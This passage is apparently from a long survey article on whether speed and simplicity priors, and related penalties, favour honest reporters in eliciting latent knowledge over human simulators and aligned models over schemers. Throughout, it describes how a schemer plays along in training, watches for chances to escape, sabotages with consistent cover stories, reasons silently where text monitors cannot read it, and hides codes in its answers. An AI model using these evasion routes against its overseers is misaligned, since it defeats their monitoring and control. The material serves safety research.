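loss = error on the training questions + λ × time taken to answer

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The human simulator has to do inference in the whole human Bayes net to answer even one question. The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred, which seems to take much less computation.

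The simulator may be able to reuse the predictor's model of people, but this shortens the simulator's description more than it reduces its computation. The predictor may contain everything needed to work out what a person would believe about some footage, but it only needs to do so if that belief affects what the camera will show. Otherwise, the simulator has to run the model of a person itself. If a guard in the vault is watching the same footage, however, the predictor might need to work out what the guard believes to predict what the guard will do.

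As with description length, the translator's advantage may not last as the predictor grows. If the predictor's net has 10^13 nodes, answering almost any question could require looking at a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if each look takes little. A simulator that always did a fixed amount of work would then be the faster reporter.

However, the simulator's work may not be fixed. Some inference problems become exponentially harder as they get larger, so exact inference about the real world is infeasible and the simulator can only approximate the answer. It may get more questions right the longer it works. The translator starts from inference the predictor has already done, and this head start might grow with the predictor.

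The objection is that the training questions may be too easy for this to matter. If the simulator can do all the inference they require, it again does a fixed amount of computation. Adding hard questions doesn't necessarily help. A question about the text of a well-encrypted message, for example, gives the translator no advantage if the predictor can't infer the text either. The useful questions are those that the predictor has already answered but that take the simulator a lot of computation. These may be hard to label, because the labellers have to do inference in the same human net that the simulator copies, and would probably need much more time per question than the simulator gets.

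Translation would also have to save more time, relative to the complexity it adds, than any other way of speeding up the simulator. Otherwise, training might find a different shortcut instead. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of questions that met all these conditions. They wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than those to their earlier proposals, and left the idea for further research.

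They also describe a case where translation is slower, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. The imaginary humans in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that move across the grid. The predictor infers the state of every cell but doesn't group the cells into objects. The translator therefore has to find an object by matching its pattern cell by cell, which takes time proportional to the number of cells. Human inference uses the coarser counts, and Christiano and colleagues assume that the time it takes grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator does less computation.

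### The schemer's extra steps

An aligned model can start on its task immediately, but a schemer must first reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should play along, and then work out what behavior the training process rewards. In the talk, Hubinger treats speed as the one respect in which deceptive models simply do worse.

According to Carlsmith, deciding to play along may take the least computation of any part of scheming. The schemer must also keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape or take over. Carlsmith compares this to planning a theft in a surveillance state where the police stage temptations and control much of what people hear. A schemer that checks too much neglects its task and loses reward, but if it waits too long, developers have time to improve their safeguards, and it may even help them do so.

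Some schemers might also sabotage their developers' work during training, which would take more thought because they would need cover stories that stayed consistent under scrutiny. A saboteur in the Manhattan Project, unlike a spy, could not have acted like a loyal employee most of the time. But the extra thought might be small for a schemer much more capable than its overseers, just as an adult can easily fool children.

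Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer uses to decide to play along. In a network with 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, a ten-step decision would use about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. On Carlsmith's cautious estimate, the schemer's simpler goal saves at most about 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. Carlsmith therefore guesses that scheming's speed disadvantage outweighs its simplicity advantage.

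This comparison assumes that 1 per cent of the computation is worth about as much as 1 per cent of the parameters, which nobody has shown. The assumption could be wrong by a factor of several hundred without changing the result. Carlsmith is more worried that both differences are too small to matter. Other influences on training, such as how early developers stop it, could easily outweigh them.

### Remembering the conclusion

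A schemer might not need to repeat its reasoning about what training rewards. Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a model with some form of memory could store the conclusion and look it up when needed. Scheming would then require no extra computation beyond the lookup.

Caching also has drawbacks. Carlsmith notes that the conclusion "do well in training" is easier to store than the answer to whether now is a good time to defect, which the schemer may have to check repeatedly. A stored conclusion may also take up parameters, which would reduce the schemer's advantage in simplicity. And once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour, gradient descent might keep it and remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

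An anonymous post from April 2022, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, develops the case for optimism by comparing three simplified programs. The honest program stores a good approximation of the training objective and pursues it. The simple deceiver stores the simplest possible goal and works out in every episode that it should pursue the training objective for now. The fast deceiver stores both the training objective and its own goal, and switches between them when it detects a sign that it is no longer in training. That sign might be the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for the developers to factor, which means they could not have put its factors in a test.

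The fast deceiver has an extra goal and an extra check, which make it slightly longer than the honest program, and running the check makes it slightly slower. Any mixture of simplicity and speed therefore favours the honest program over the fast deceiver. The simple deceiver is shorter than the honest program but slower, so which of those two is favoured depends on how many bits of program length count as much as one step of computation.

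The post argues that storing a useful fact usually takes less computation than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before it finds the right one. As evidence, it cites chess programs, which need an exponential increase in computing power to match a few years of human improvements to their search rules. The post admits that this intuition is vague, and warns that the argument fails if a model has a memory that lasts from one episode to the next, because the schemer could do its reasoning once and reuse the result in all later episodes. It therefore recommends that developers avoid giving models such memory.

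### The range of weights that works

The following examples give each candidate a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = bits + w × steps

Each step counts as w bits, where w is the weight. All the figures for reporters are invented. The lookup table stores the answers to the training questions and computes almost nothing.

| w | Human simulator (10,000 bits; 50,000 steps) | Direct translator (15,000 bits; 10,000 steps) | Lookup table (100,000 bits; 100 steps) |
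|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **15,000** | 16,000 | 100,010 |
| 1 | 60,000 | **25,000** | 100,100 |
| 10 | 510,000 | 115,000 | **101,000** |

The translator takes 5,000 more bits than the simulator but 40,000 fewer steps, so it beats the simulator when w is above 5,000/40,000 = 0.125. It takes 85,000 fewer bits than the lookup table but 9,900 more steps, so it beats the table when w is below 85,000/9,900, or about 8.6. The translator therefore beats both when w is between 0.125 and about 8.6.

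This range gets narrower as the translator's description gets longer. If the description were 60,000 bits long and the number of steps stayed the same, the translator would win only for w between 1.25 and about 4. Above roughly 82,000 bits, it would not win for any w. Hubinger argues more generally in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a speed penalty needs a simplicity term to rule out lookup tables, but the same term can rule out a translator whose description is long enough. Hubinger therefore doesn't expect speed alone to solve the worst case, in which the translator can be arbitrarily more complex than the simulator.

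For schemers, the differences of 50 bits and 10 steps come from Carlsmith's estimates. The totals are invented.

| w | Aligned model (1,050 bits; 1,000 steps) | Schemer (1,000 bits; 1,010 steps) | Lookup table (30,000 bits; 100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,050 | **2,010** | 30,100 |
| 10 | **11,050** | 11,100 | 31,000 |
| 40 | 41,050 | 41,400 | **34,000** |

The aligned model beats the schemer when w is above 50/10 = 5, and it beats the lookup table when w is below 28,950/900, or about 32. If caching reduces the schemer's extra reasoning to a single step, the aligned model beats the schemer only when w is above 50. The lookup table beats the aligned model at those values, so the aligned model doesn't win for any w.

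But caching may be less effective than this. If the schemer still needed four steps to check for a chance to defect, it would have five extra steps in all, and the aligned model would win for w between 10 and 32. If the schemer had only one extra step but needed 30 bits to store its conclusion, the aligned model would win for w between 20 and 32. A difference of a few steps or a few dozen bits can therefore determine whether any weight works, and nobody can measure either in a real network.

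### Choosing a weight without seeing the failure

Showing that a good weight exists doesn't show how to find it, and Hubinger regards this as one of the main arguments against speed priors. Circuit size avoids this difficulty because it has no separate weight to set. However, Hubinger knows of no reason why circuit size's built-in balance between complexity and computation should or shouldn't suit either problem.

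In the examples, developers can easily detect a weight that is too high, because training then produces a lookup table, which does badly on new questions even when people know the answers. A weight that is too low produces a human simulator or a schemer, which may pass every such test. Developers could therefore raise w until the model starts to do badly on new questions, then lower it slightly. This would put w just below the upper limit of the range, if there is a range. If caching has eliminated the range, the same procedure produces a schemer without any warning to the developers.

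*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes a similar procedure that starts with fast programs. Developers first let a network run only a few times on each problem, feeding its output back in, and allow more passes only if it can't learn the task. The hope is that the honest program will become good enough before the simple deceiver has time to work out what to do. For this to work, each increase in the limit must be small. If scheming takes ten extra steps and each pass adds a thousand, the first limit that lets the honest program finish will probably let the schemer finish too.

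Lookup tables are an extreme case of a shortcut that is fast in training and fails afterwards. Hubinger gives the example of a model that learns to predict balls bouncing in a box. If the balls mostly collide with their neighbours during training, a fast model will check only those neighbours. With 100 balls, checking every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, whereas checking only neighbouring pairs takes 300 if each ball has six neighbours. The fast model fails once the balls start to mix. More varied training data would prevent this failure, because a model that checked only neighbours would then make mistakes in training.

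A table isn't always the fastest option either. A circuit needs a depth of about 20 gates to pick one of a million stored answers, but it can tell whether a number is odd by reading the last bit. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* also pointed out that a large table takes up physical space, so signals need time to cross it. A cube of a million entries is 100 entries wide. Hubinger replied that the tasks people care about are unlikely to be so simple that computing the answer takes less depth than looking it up in a table.

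*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* suggests testing for generalization to reject lookup tables, but this may not be enough. A commenter replied that most of the models that passed would still be much like lookup tables, changed only as much as needed to pass. Such a reporter could be a table with a few extra rules that cover the test questions. It isn't deliberately dishonest, but it is no use for detecting a new kind of tampering.

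### Double descent, and width against depth

Experiments on network size suggest another drawback of speed priors. As a network gets larger, its error on new examples often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes at about the size where the network first fits its training data perfectly. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives the example of language models trained to translate text. If the number of parameters measures computation, the fastest network that fits the data is the one at the peak, so a strict speed prior would select the network that generalizes worst.

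Hubinger explains double descent by arguing that a larger network has room for algorithms that take more computation but are simpler, and that these generalize better because real-world data tend to follow simple rules. On this account, double descent is evidence against speed priors but not against simplicity priors, even though the number of parameters can also serve as a measure of complexity. Hubinger predicts that double descent would disappear if researchers could add models in order of simplicity instead of size. The talk calls speed bias "extremely uncompetitive", since developers build larger models because more computation improves performance.

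*Musings on the Speed Prior* replies that developers might be able to penalize a network's depth (its number of layers) heavily without losing much performance. A network's parameter count depends on both its depth and its width (the number of neurons in each layer), and scaling studies have found that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well. A commenter adds that double-descent experiments vary the width, and that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. If so, these experiments provide little evidence about a penalty on depth.

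The reply works only for priors on depth or on maximum running time, and these leave out some of a schemer's computation. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the model finishes reasoning about its own goal before it starts on the task. If a wide network can do both at once, scheming may add no depth. A penalty on total computation would still count the extra reasoning, but double descent suggests that this kind of penalty would hurt performance.

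Hubinger also considers whether a speed prior or a simplicity prior describes the world better. The basic equations of particle physics fit on a page but are very slow to simulate, which suggests that a simplicity prior suits physics better. Living things, by contrast, have evolved to save energy. The human brain has a large memory and does slow, largely parallel computation, so it seems suited to algorithms with few sequential steps. A speed prior might therefore be good for predicting people and animals. These considerations bear on how capable a model trained with a speed penalty would be, but they don't show whether it would be honest.

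Developers have reasons besides safety to save computation. With a fixed compute budget, letting a model think for twice as long on each training problem means training it on half as many problems. Some bias towards speed may therefore arise without any safety policy. Hubinger thinks a stronger bias towards speed would probably make models safer, but doubts that it is the best way to trade performance for safety.

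### A fast search can find a slow program

A speed penalty on the whole model may not apply in the same way to the algorithms the model finds. Suppose a model solves each new problem by searching for a program and then running it. After 1,000 tries it would find a simple program that takes 50 steps to run, and after a million tries it would find a complicated one that takes 10. If each try takes one step, the total is 1,050 steps with the simple program and 1,000,010 with the complicated one. A speed prior on the whole process therefore favours the search that stops at the simple program, even though that program takes five times as many steps to run.

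Hubinger developed this idea in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He assumes that there is a set of tasks that the smallest possible circuit performs by searching for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and then following it. He also assumes that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy. He proves that there is then a single task for which the smallest circuit behaves deceptively. The proof combines the original tasks into one, which begins by choosing between them at random. The same circuit is still the smallest that achieves the required average performance, and it still finds the deceptive policy when it gets the task that leads to it.

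The proof doesn't make the premises any more likely. One commenter noticed that it uses no property specific to deception and doesn't need the circuit to perform a search. It would work equally well for any other behaviour that the circuit showed on one of the tasks. In effect, it shows that minimal circuits can be deceptive on a set of tasks if and only if they can be deceptive on a single task. Most of the case for worrying therefore depends on the informal claim that fast searches tend to find simple programs, and on the earlier argument that simple programs tend to be deceptive.

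Another commenter asked why the fastest circuit would search at all. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good policy directly, but a circuit selected for speed could have the right policy for each task built in. Hubinger replied that built-in policies take more gates as the number of tasks grows, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. For example, gradient descent is probably the best way to minimize a function if there are enough different functions to handle. The commenter still expected fast programs to rely on good specialized rules instead of a general search.

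The same difficulty arises for reporters. Christiano and colleagues discuss a predictor that trains a new model while making a prediction, perhaps to simulate some unusual objects more quickly. The new model may contain knowledge that the reporter can't read, so the reporter has to train an inner reporter to translate it. The fastest way might be to train the inner reporter to answer as a human would. Even if the speed penalty on the outer reporter favours honest translation, it may do nothing to make the inner reporter honest.

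Hubinger thinks this problem extends beyond speed, since the simplest search for a program may not look for the simplest program. A complete solution would need a prior that favours models that use the same prior in their own searches. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* leaves open whether such a prior exists.

Two researchers whom Hubinger mentored in 2022 looked for one. One used a maze as a simplified version of the problem. The route through the maze takes the fewest steps but needs many instructions. The maze also has fire escapes, which need only one instruction, "walk straight", but lead into long tunnels. The researcher proposed training a model on mazes with part of the route already filled in, so that it might learn fast ways to finish short stretches and combine them instead of searching for a strategy. The researcher eventually presented this as a failed approach.

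The other researcher considered only circuits in which no gate's output goes to more than one place. If such a circuit is as small as possible, each of its parts must be too, so the penalty does apply to the inner algorithms. But the circuit has to recompute an intermediate result every time it needs it, which would probably prevent it from generalizing. The researcher reported that roughly none of the ideas tried that summer had worked.

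### Charging for written reasoning

Developers can also penalize average computation directly. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* discusses letting a network run several times on a problem and penalizing it for the average number of passes. Another option is to attach outputs to the network's intermediate layers and reward it for answering early. A model that was already deceptive could undermine this second method by making its early layers perform badly, so that training let it compute for longer.

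Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make the first method easier to apply, because developers can penalize each token a model writes. Hubinger had already suggested in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that written reasoning could create a bias towards models that are fast on average, if the model has an incentive to keep its reasoning as short as possible on each input. Hubinger also warned in that talk that the text may not reveal what a model is doing, because the model could still be deceptive in the computation behind each token.

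Because a model can reason without writing, a penalty on the length of its written reasoning has a limited effect on schemers. In Carlsmith's example, deciding to play along takes ten steps, and the network performs up to 10,000 each time it runs. A schemer could therefore make the decision without writing anything and avoid the penalty. The penalty would be larger for a schemer that had to write out its plans, for instance to check a complicated opportunity to escape. But the schemer could respond by doing more of this reasoning silently, where people who monitor the text can't read it.

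For reporters, the effect of a speed prior depends on how the simulator works out what a person would say. If it writes out the person's reasoning, a penalty on length favours a translator that can state the answer immediately. But a person who sees a diamond on the screen can conclude that it is there without a long argument, and a simulator can give that answer just as briefly. The penalty therefore favours the translator only on questions that people have to think hard about.

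## Other penalties, and whether a fix for one problem would fix the other

Penalties on length and running time can apply to any program. Christiano and colleagues also looked for penalties that exploit the human simulator's reliance on the predicted footage alone, since the direct translator uses the predictor's intermediate computations instead. They expected that techniques good enough to solve ELK "would likely be directly applicable to deceptive alignment". Whether they would apply depends on whether a schemer differs from an aligned model in a way the same penalties can detect.

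### Reading the predictor before it finishes

A predictor computes its variables in some order, ending with the footage. Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter choose which variables to read, then penalize it for all the computation the predictor needed to produce them. They would also penalize the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest without penalty.

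Suppose a robber steals the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "no" once the predictor has predicted the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has predicted whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a viewer will believe.

This penalty fails if the viewer's belief is settled before the truth is. For example, a robber might first hack the camera so that it will always show a diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the hack, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may still not take it. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it finds a good argument that the diamond is safe *or* that viewers will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, training may favour it, and the reporter will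 then miss this theft.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Several contestants proposed limiting how many of the predictor's variables the reporter could read, instead of how late those variables came. The counterexample is much the same, because working out what people will believe sometimes takes fewer variables than working out what is true. Developers could restrict the reporter to a small set of variables chosen in advance for each question, but an honest reporter might then be unable to answer, because a predictor may not store a given kind of fact in a predictable place.

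For a schemer, the late variable would be its conclusion about what training rewards. But a corrigibly aligned model also has to work out what its developers want before it acts, so both are delayed by much the same computation. The schemer's only additional delay is the reasoning that leads it to play along. An ordinary speed penalty already covers that reasoning, and a schemer with a memory can avoid most of the penalty.

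### Counting predictors and counting goals

A translator interprets the variables of one particular predictor. It might report a diamond whenever variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce gibberish with a predictor that used those variables for something else. The simulator needs only the footage, so it gives plausible answers with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with.

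A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the predictor it expects. Before each answer it checks a random part of the predictor against the description, and it gives nonsense answers if they don't match. It then works with exactly one predictor, and the check takes little computation. The cheat only costs the bits needed to store the description, so the translator is sure to lose unless, roughly,

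K(translator) < K(simulator) + K(predictor)

For a predictor with a trillion-bit description, this is a generous allowance. But a predictor can have a short description and still be huge when it runs, like a model of physics in which every atom obeys the same few laws. Such a predictor must also encode what the room is likely to contain at the start, though, including people, and that takes many bits. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because the simulator describes people too and would get the same credit for it, but they don't consider the question fully settled.

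Two contestants proposed penalising any reporter that developers could easily *change* into one that works with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that training might find an obfuscated simulator, whose code is so scrambled that adapting it is as hard as learning a new simulator. If the plain simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, the scrambled one can be too.

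The closest counterpart for schemers is to count goals instead of predictors. A schemer would behave just as well in training if its desire for paperclips were replaced with a desire for gold coins, whereas changing an aligned model's goal would change its behavior. Suppose 2^20 different goals would make a model scheme. A penalty of log₂(2^20) = 20 bits on each schemer would divide their combined weight by 2^20, so an aligned model would compete with the equivalent of one schemer.

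That schemer could still have the shorter description. It could also cheat as the reporter does, by storing a second copy of its goal and misbehaving in training if the two copies differ. The penalty can therefore disadvantage a schemer by at most the length of its goal, which should be short according to the simplicity argument. For a reporter, the limit is the length of an entire predictor, so the penalty can penalize simulators far more heavily than schemers. The penalty is also easier to apply to reporters, because developers know which part of the system is the predictor but may not be able to find a model's goal and replace it.

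### Suspicious correlations

People who compare many of a reporter's answers may notice patterns that no single answer reveals. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. The system sometimes accesses one memory location repeatedly, which looks harmless but is the first step in corrupting the camera. When this happens, the predictor assigns a 49 per cent probability to tampering and 1 per cent to a successful defence, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't understand the significance of the memory access and would give each event a probability of 1 per cent. When they see a diamond that looks safe, they consider the two explanations equally likely.

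| Reports after the memory access | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |

The simulator hardly ever reports both events, because either one is enough to explain the footage. Developers could penalise this negative correlation. To escape the penalty, a simulator would have to consider other inputs developers might test it on, and there are exponentially many. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the complexity-theory result that a weak verifier can check much harder claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one.

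A bad reporter might still learn to fake the right correlations. This requires finding the direction in which people are mistaken, which seems to require running the huge predictor on many inputs. But a medium-sized model might reveal the same mistakes. If the human's Bayes net has size N and the predictor's has size 10^12 × N, a reporter could run a model of size 2N many times with almost no computation compared with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They still think some check might make honesty require much less computation than cheating.

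Consistency checks penalise the simulator because it treats each question separately. A schemer doesn't have this weakness, since its plan already covers the whole of training and an inconsistent story would endanger it. Detecting a schemer requires comparing its behaviour in training with its behaviour when it has a real chance to defect, and a check on training inputs only covers its behaviour in training.

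### Rewarding answers that vary

Some contestants started from two futures with identical footage. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The simulator gives the same answers in both futures, while the translator's answers differ. Developers might therefore reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or sensitive to changes in the predictor's state.

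The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. It computes which situations a person would consider possible after watching the footage, then uses the seed to pick one to describe. Its answers vary a great deal but have no connection to what happened.

A better version rewards the reporter only if its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Developers can make this harder by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that did this, because defeating them takes a more pessimistic assumption. It must be assumed that some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, are so loosely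 connected to everything else that the reporter can freely choose its answers about them to carry its code. Whether someone has tampered with the camera can be a fact of this kind, because the footage doesn't settle it.

Rewarding sensitivity would, if anything, favour schemers. A schemer understands both futures as well as an aligned model does, but unlike an aligned model, it changes its behaviour when it gets a real chance to defect.

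Another prize-winning idea, penalising abrupt changes, seems more promising against schemers. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The translator gives nearly the same answer about every attempt, but the simulator's answer flips on the first attempt in which the camera misses the screen going up. A schemer's behaviour would also change abruptly once its chance of success passed some threshold.

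The objection for reporters is that a tiny change in a predictor's internal state, such as one that adds the word "not" to a sentence, can represent a large change in the world. Schemers present a further difficulty because developers can't observe one with a real opportunity unless they give it that opportunity, whereas they can run a reporter on a predicted theft without knowing the right answer.

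### Why simplicity keeps coming back

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger describes a pattern in these attempts. Many extra terms help the translator more than the simulator, but none that Hubinger has found works without a simplicity term beside it. A reward for variable answers, for example, is easiest to maximise with noise. So the total penalty has the form

score = K(reporter) + λ × extra penalty

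where a lower score is better and λ is the weight on the extra penalty. The translator wins only if

λ × (simulator's extra penalty − translator's extra penalty) > K(translator) − K(simulator)

In the worst case, the right-hand side can grow without limit. The left-hand side would have to grow with it, but a cheat can stop that. If the simulator can avoid the extra penalty by adding 3,000 bits, the translator loses once it is more than 3,000 bits longer than the original simulator, whatever λ is. The extra term lets developers use somewhat larger predictors before the simulator wins, but it doesn't stop the simulator from winning eventually.

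Hubinger gives a similar reply about speed and deceptive alignment, but deceptive alignment may be the easier problem for developers. If Carlsmith is right that a schemer's goal saves at most about 50 bits, an extra penalty worth 51 bits would be enough to outweigh the saving. So a penalty that fails on reporters in the worst case might work against schemers, provided it affects them at all. Of the penalties above, only those on late variables and on the number of goals would clearly affect schemers, and both effects may be small.

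Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about reporters than Hubinger. Even if the best-scoring reporter is dishonest, the penalties might force it to contain a direct translator. The reporter that stops early, for instance, still looks for arguments that the diamond is safe, and only adds a bad shortcut. Developers could then try to extract the translator through *imitative generalization*, which means searching for information that helps people do a task, rather than training a network to do it. People could decline to use the shortcut. Christiano and colleagues considered it plausible, but less than 50 per cent likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for this to work.

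### Would an honest reporter expose a schemer?

The two problems also share a history. Christiano first worried that gradient descent would produce a competent agent with its own goals, and considered using imitative generalization to learn what the agent would know instead of training it. But people can't use that knowledge safely if it is expressed in terms they don't understand, so they need an honest translator.

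An honest reporter would reveal some of a schemer's plans. Christiano and colleagues limit ELK to plain questions about the outside world, which excludes questions about what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". If a schemer proposed a plan that it knew would corrupt the camera, an honest reporter could reveal this, and people could reject the plan without knowing the motive. But a schemer that is still pretending to be aligned may have no harmful plan for the reporter to reveal. To train a reporter on questions about intentions, developers would need cases where they already knew the answer, including some models they knew to be schemers.

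Plain questions can also miss harm that works in ways people don't understand. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who picks a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their time to making paperclips, without ever noticing anything wrong. An honest reporter may describe the influence as chance, because ELK doesn't require it to explain causes missing from the human's model of the world. Christiano and colleagues propose handling such manipulation separately by comparing what the same person would conclude after many different advertisements.

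Honest answers wouldn't prevent scheming. Christiano and colleagues hope to use them to build a reward that is safe for an AI to maximise, but they acknowledge that a model trained on this reward might still behave well only during training. Getting rid of schemers wouldn't guarantee honest reporters either. The human simulator has no long-term goals, so a method that removed all such goals would leave it unchanged.

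### A reporter with plans of its own

A powerful enough reporter could become something like a schemer. Christiano and colleagues discuss networks that optimize internally, for example by using a model of the world to choose the answer that should get the lowest loss. Such a network could probably identify questions that could not have appeared in training. These include questions about tampering that no human can detect, so the network might answer them in any way.

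The claim about transfer is most convincing when applied to a full solution to ELK. Such a solution has to work however training shapes the network, including when it produces a reporter that reasons about its own training, so anyone who had one would already have solved a form of deceptive alignment. But the penalties above address ontology mismatch, and Christiano and colleagues could not say whether that made up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or only 5.

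### The same output for a different reason

By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center had turned almost entirely to another approach, which doesn't require a reporter. Christiano describes it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers collect cases in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe, and use the predictor's weights to explain why it predicts that footage. When the diamond looks safe in a new case, they check whether the same explanation applies.

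For a predictor that simulates physics, the usual explanation for why the footage still shows a diamond might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the footage doesn't change, but this explanation no longer holds, because the light now reflects off a different object that the robber made to look the same.

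A realistic explanation of why the diamond looked safe would combine many reasons, and the training cases might include a little tampering. Suppose, with invented figures, that nobody tried to steal the diamond in 95 per cent of cases, a guard stopped the robber in 4.9 per cent, and tampering made the diamond look safe in 0.1 per cent. Developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad reasons account for less than 0.2 per cent of cases. Any set of reasons that covers more than 99.8 per cent might therefore contain all the good ones and nothing else. Every such set includes the guard, but one omits tampering. The method flags a new case if at least one of these sets fails to explain it, so it flags tampering and accepts the guard.

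It would also flag an ingenious defence that nobody used in training. One response is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Every honest defence affects both by keeping the diamond in place, while a robber has to tamper with each one. Developers could look for the point where the causes of the two readings first meet. Christiano found this plausible but set it aside until the notion of an explanation was clearer.

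The same method, anomaly detection, might detect a schemer at the moment it defects. Christiano imagines a video predictor that wants paperclips and predicts accurately in training to survive. During training, its predictions vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to be accurate stays fixed. If it later gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion, they vary with its strategy instead. Mark Xu said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that anomaly detection is meant to give some of the guarantee that good behaviour in training can't.

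False alarms may matter less here than in the vault, where developers need to recognise good plans that are unlike any in training. Here they can shut down a flagged model and examine the case, although Christiano notes that this may not be enough when even a brief shutdown would be catastrophic. But it is less clear that a schemer's defection has a new cause. Described broadly, a schemer does whatever best serves its goal both before and after it defects. A narrower description would separate playing along from defecting, but would probably also treat many harmless changes as new.

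Researchers have tried simpler detectors, which look for unusual patterns in a model's internal features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

### Schemers as backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently when the input contains a secret trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) treats a schemer as a backdoored version of an aligned model, with a real chance to defect as the trigger. In this analogy, ordinary training inserts the backdoor instead of an attacker.

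This comparison leads to a game that can be analysed mathematically. An attacker chooses a normal function, receives a random trigger, and then chooses a backdoored function that behaves differently on the trigger but disagrees with the normal one on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. A defender sees either the normal function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could choose two functions that differ on some input and use that input as the trigger, and the defender could only guess.

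With unlimited computation, the defender can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how many examples it takes to learn functions of this kind. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. One winning strategy is to train several new models on small samples of the suspect model's behaviour and let them vote. The samples probably miss the trigger, so the vote shows what the normal function would have done.

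Schemers seem to meet the condition on ε. Suppose a network has a billion parameters and trains on a billion examples. A schemer that misbehaved on one ordinary input in a million would do so about a thousand times in training, and training would correct it. A schemer that survives training must therefore misbehave far more rarely.

Even so, the Alignment Research Center doubts that the defence would work on real schemers. A schemer's trigger depends on careful reasoning about its situation rather than on chance, and training new models could produce schemers for the same reasons as before. The Center has similar doubts about other forms of regularization, because many regularizers may favour deceptive alignment, for instance if planning towards a goal is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives. This view is much less optimistic than the hope in 2021 that the same techniques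 would work on both problems.

A second theorem covers defenders with realistic computing power. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a function's output on the trigger alone and scramble the code so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance. The obfuscated simulator in the prize contest defeats penalties in the same way. Training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but trained networks are already hard to read. Developers have the advantage of being able to watch the whole of training. In the theorem, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the change, and a record of training might help developers in a similar way.

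Nobody in this work yet has a way to find the explanations that anomaly detection needs. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research, describes a more basic goal for the Alignment Research Center's programme, which is to predict properties of a network's outputs from its internal structure at least as accurately as by sampling (running the network on many inputs and counting the results). Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to detect schemers. If a model defects on one input in a trillion, a million samples have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including a defection.

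## What neural networks favour before training: volume in parameter space

Simplicity and speed arguments compare programs, whereas developers train a network by choosing an architecture (the arrangement of neurons and connections), setting the weights to random numbers and letting gradient descent adjust them. A prior for real networks therefore has to describe how common each behaviour is among possible settings of the weights. Researchers have measured this for small networks, and the result looks a lot like a simplicity prior.

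### From random weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. Many settings give the same function. If we draw the weights at random, the probability of getting a function f, written P(f), is the share of weight space that f occupies. (If the draw is not uniform, some regions count for more than others.)

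Their main example is a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. The network can produce almost all of them. In samples of up to ten billion random networks, some functions came up again and again, whereas we would expect no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one should appear about once in 89 draws. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

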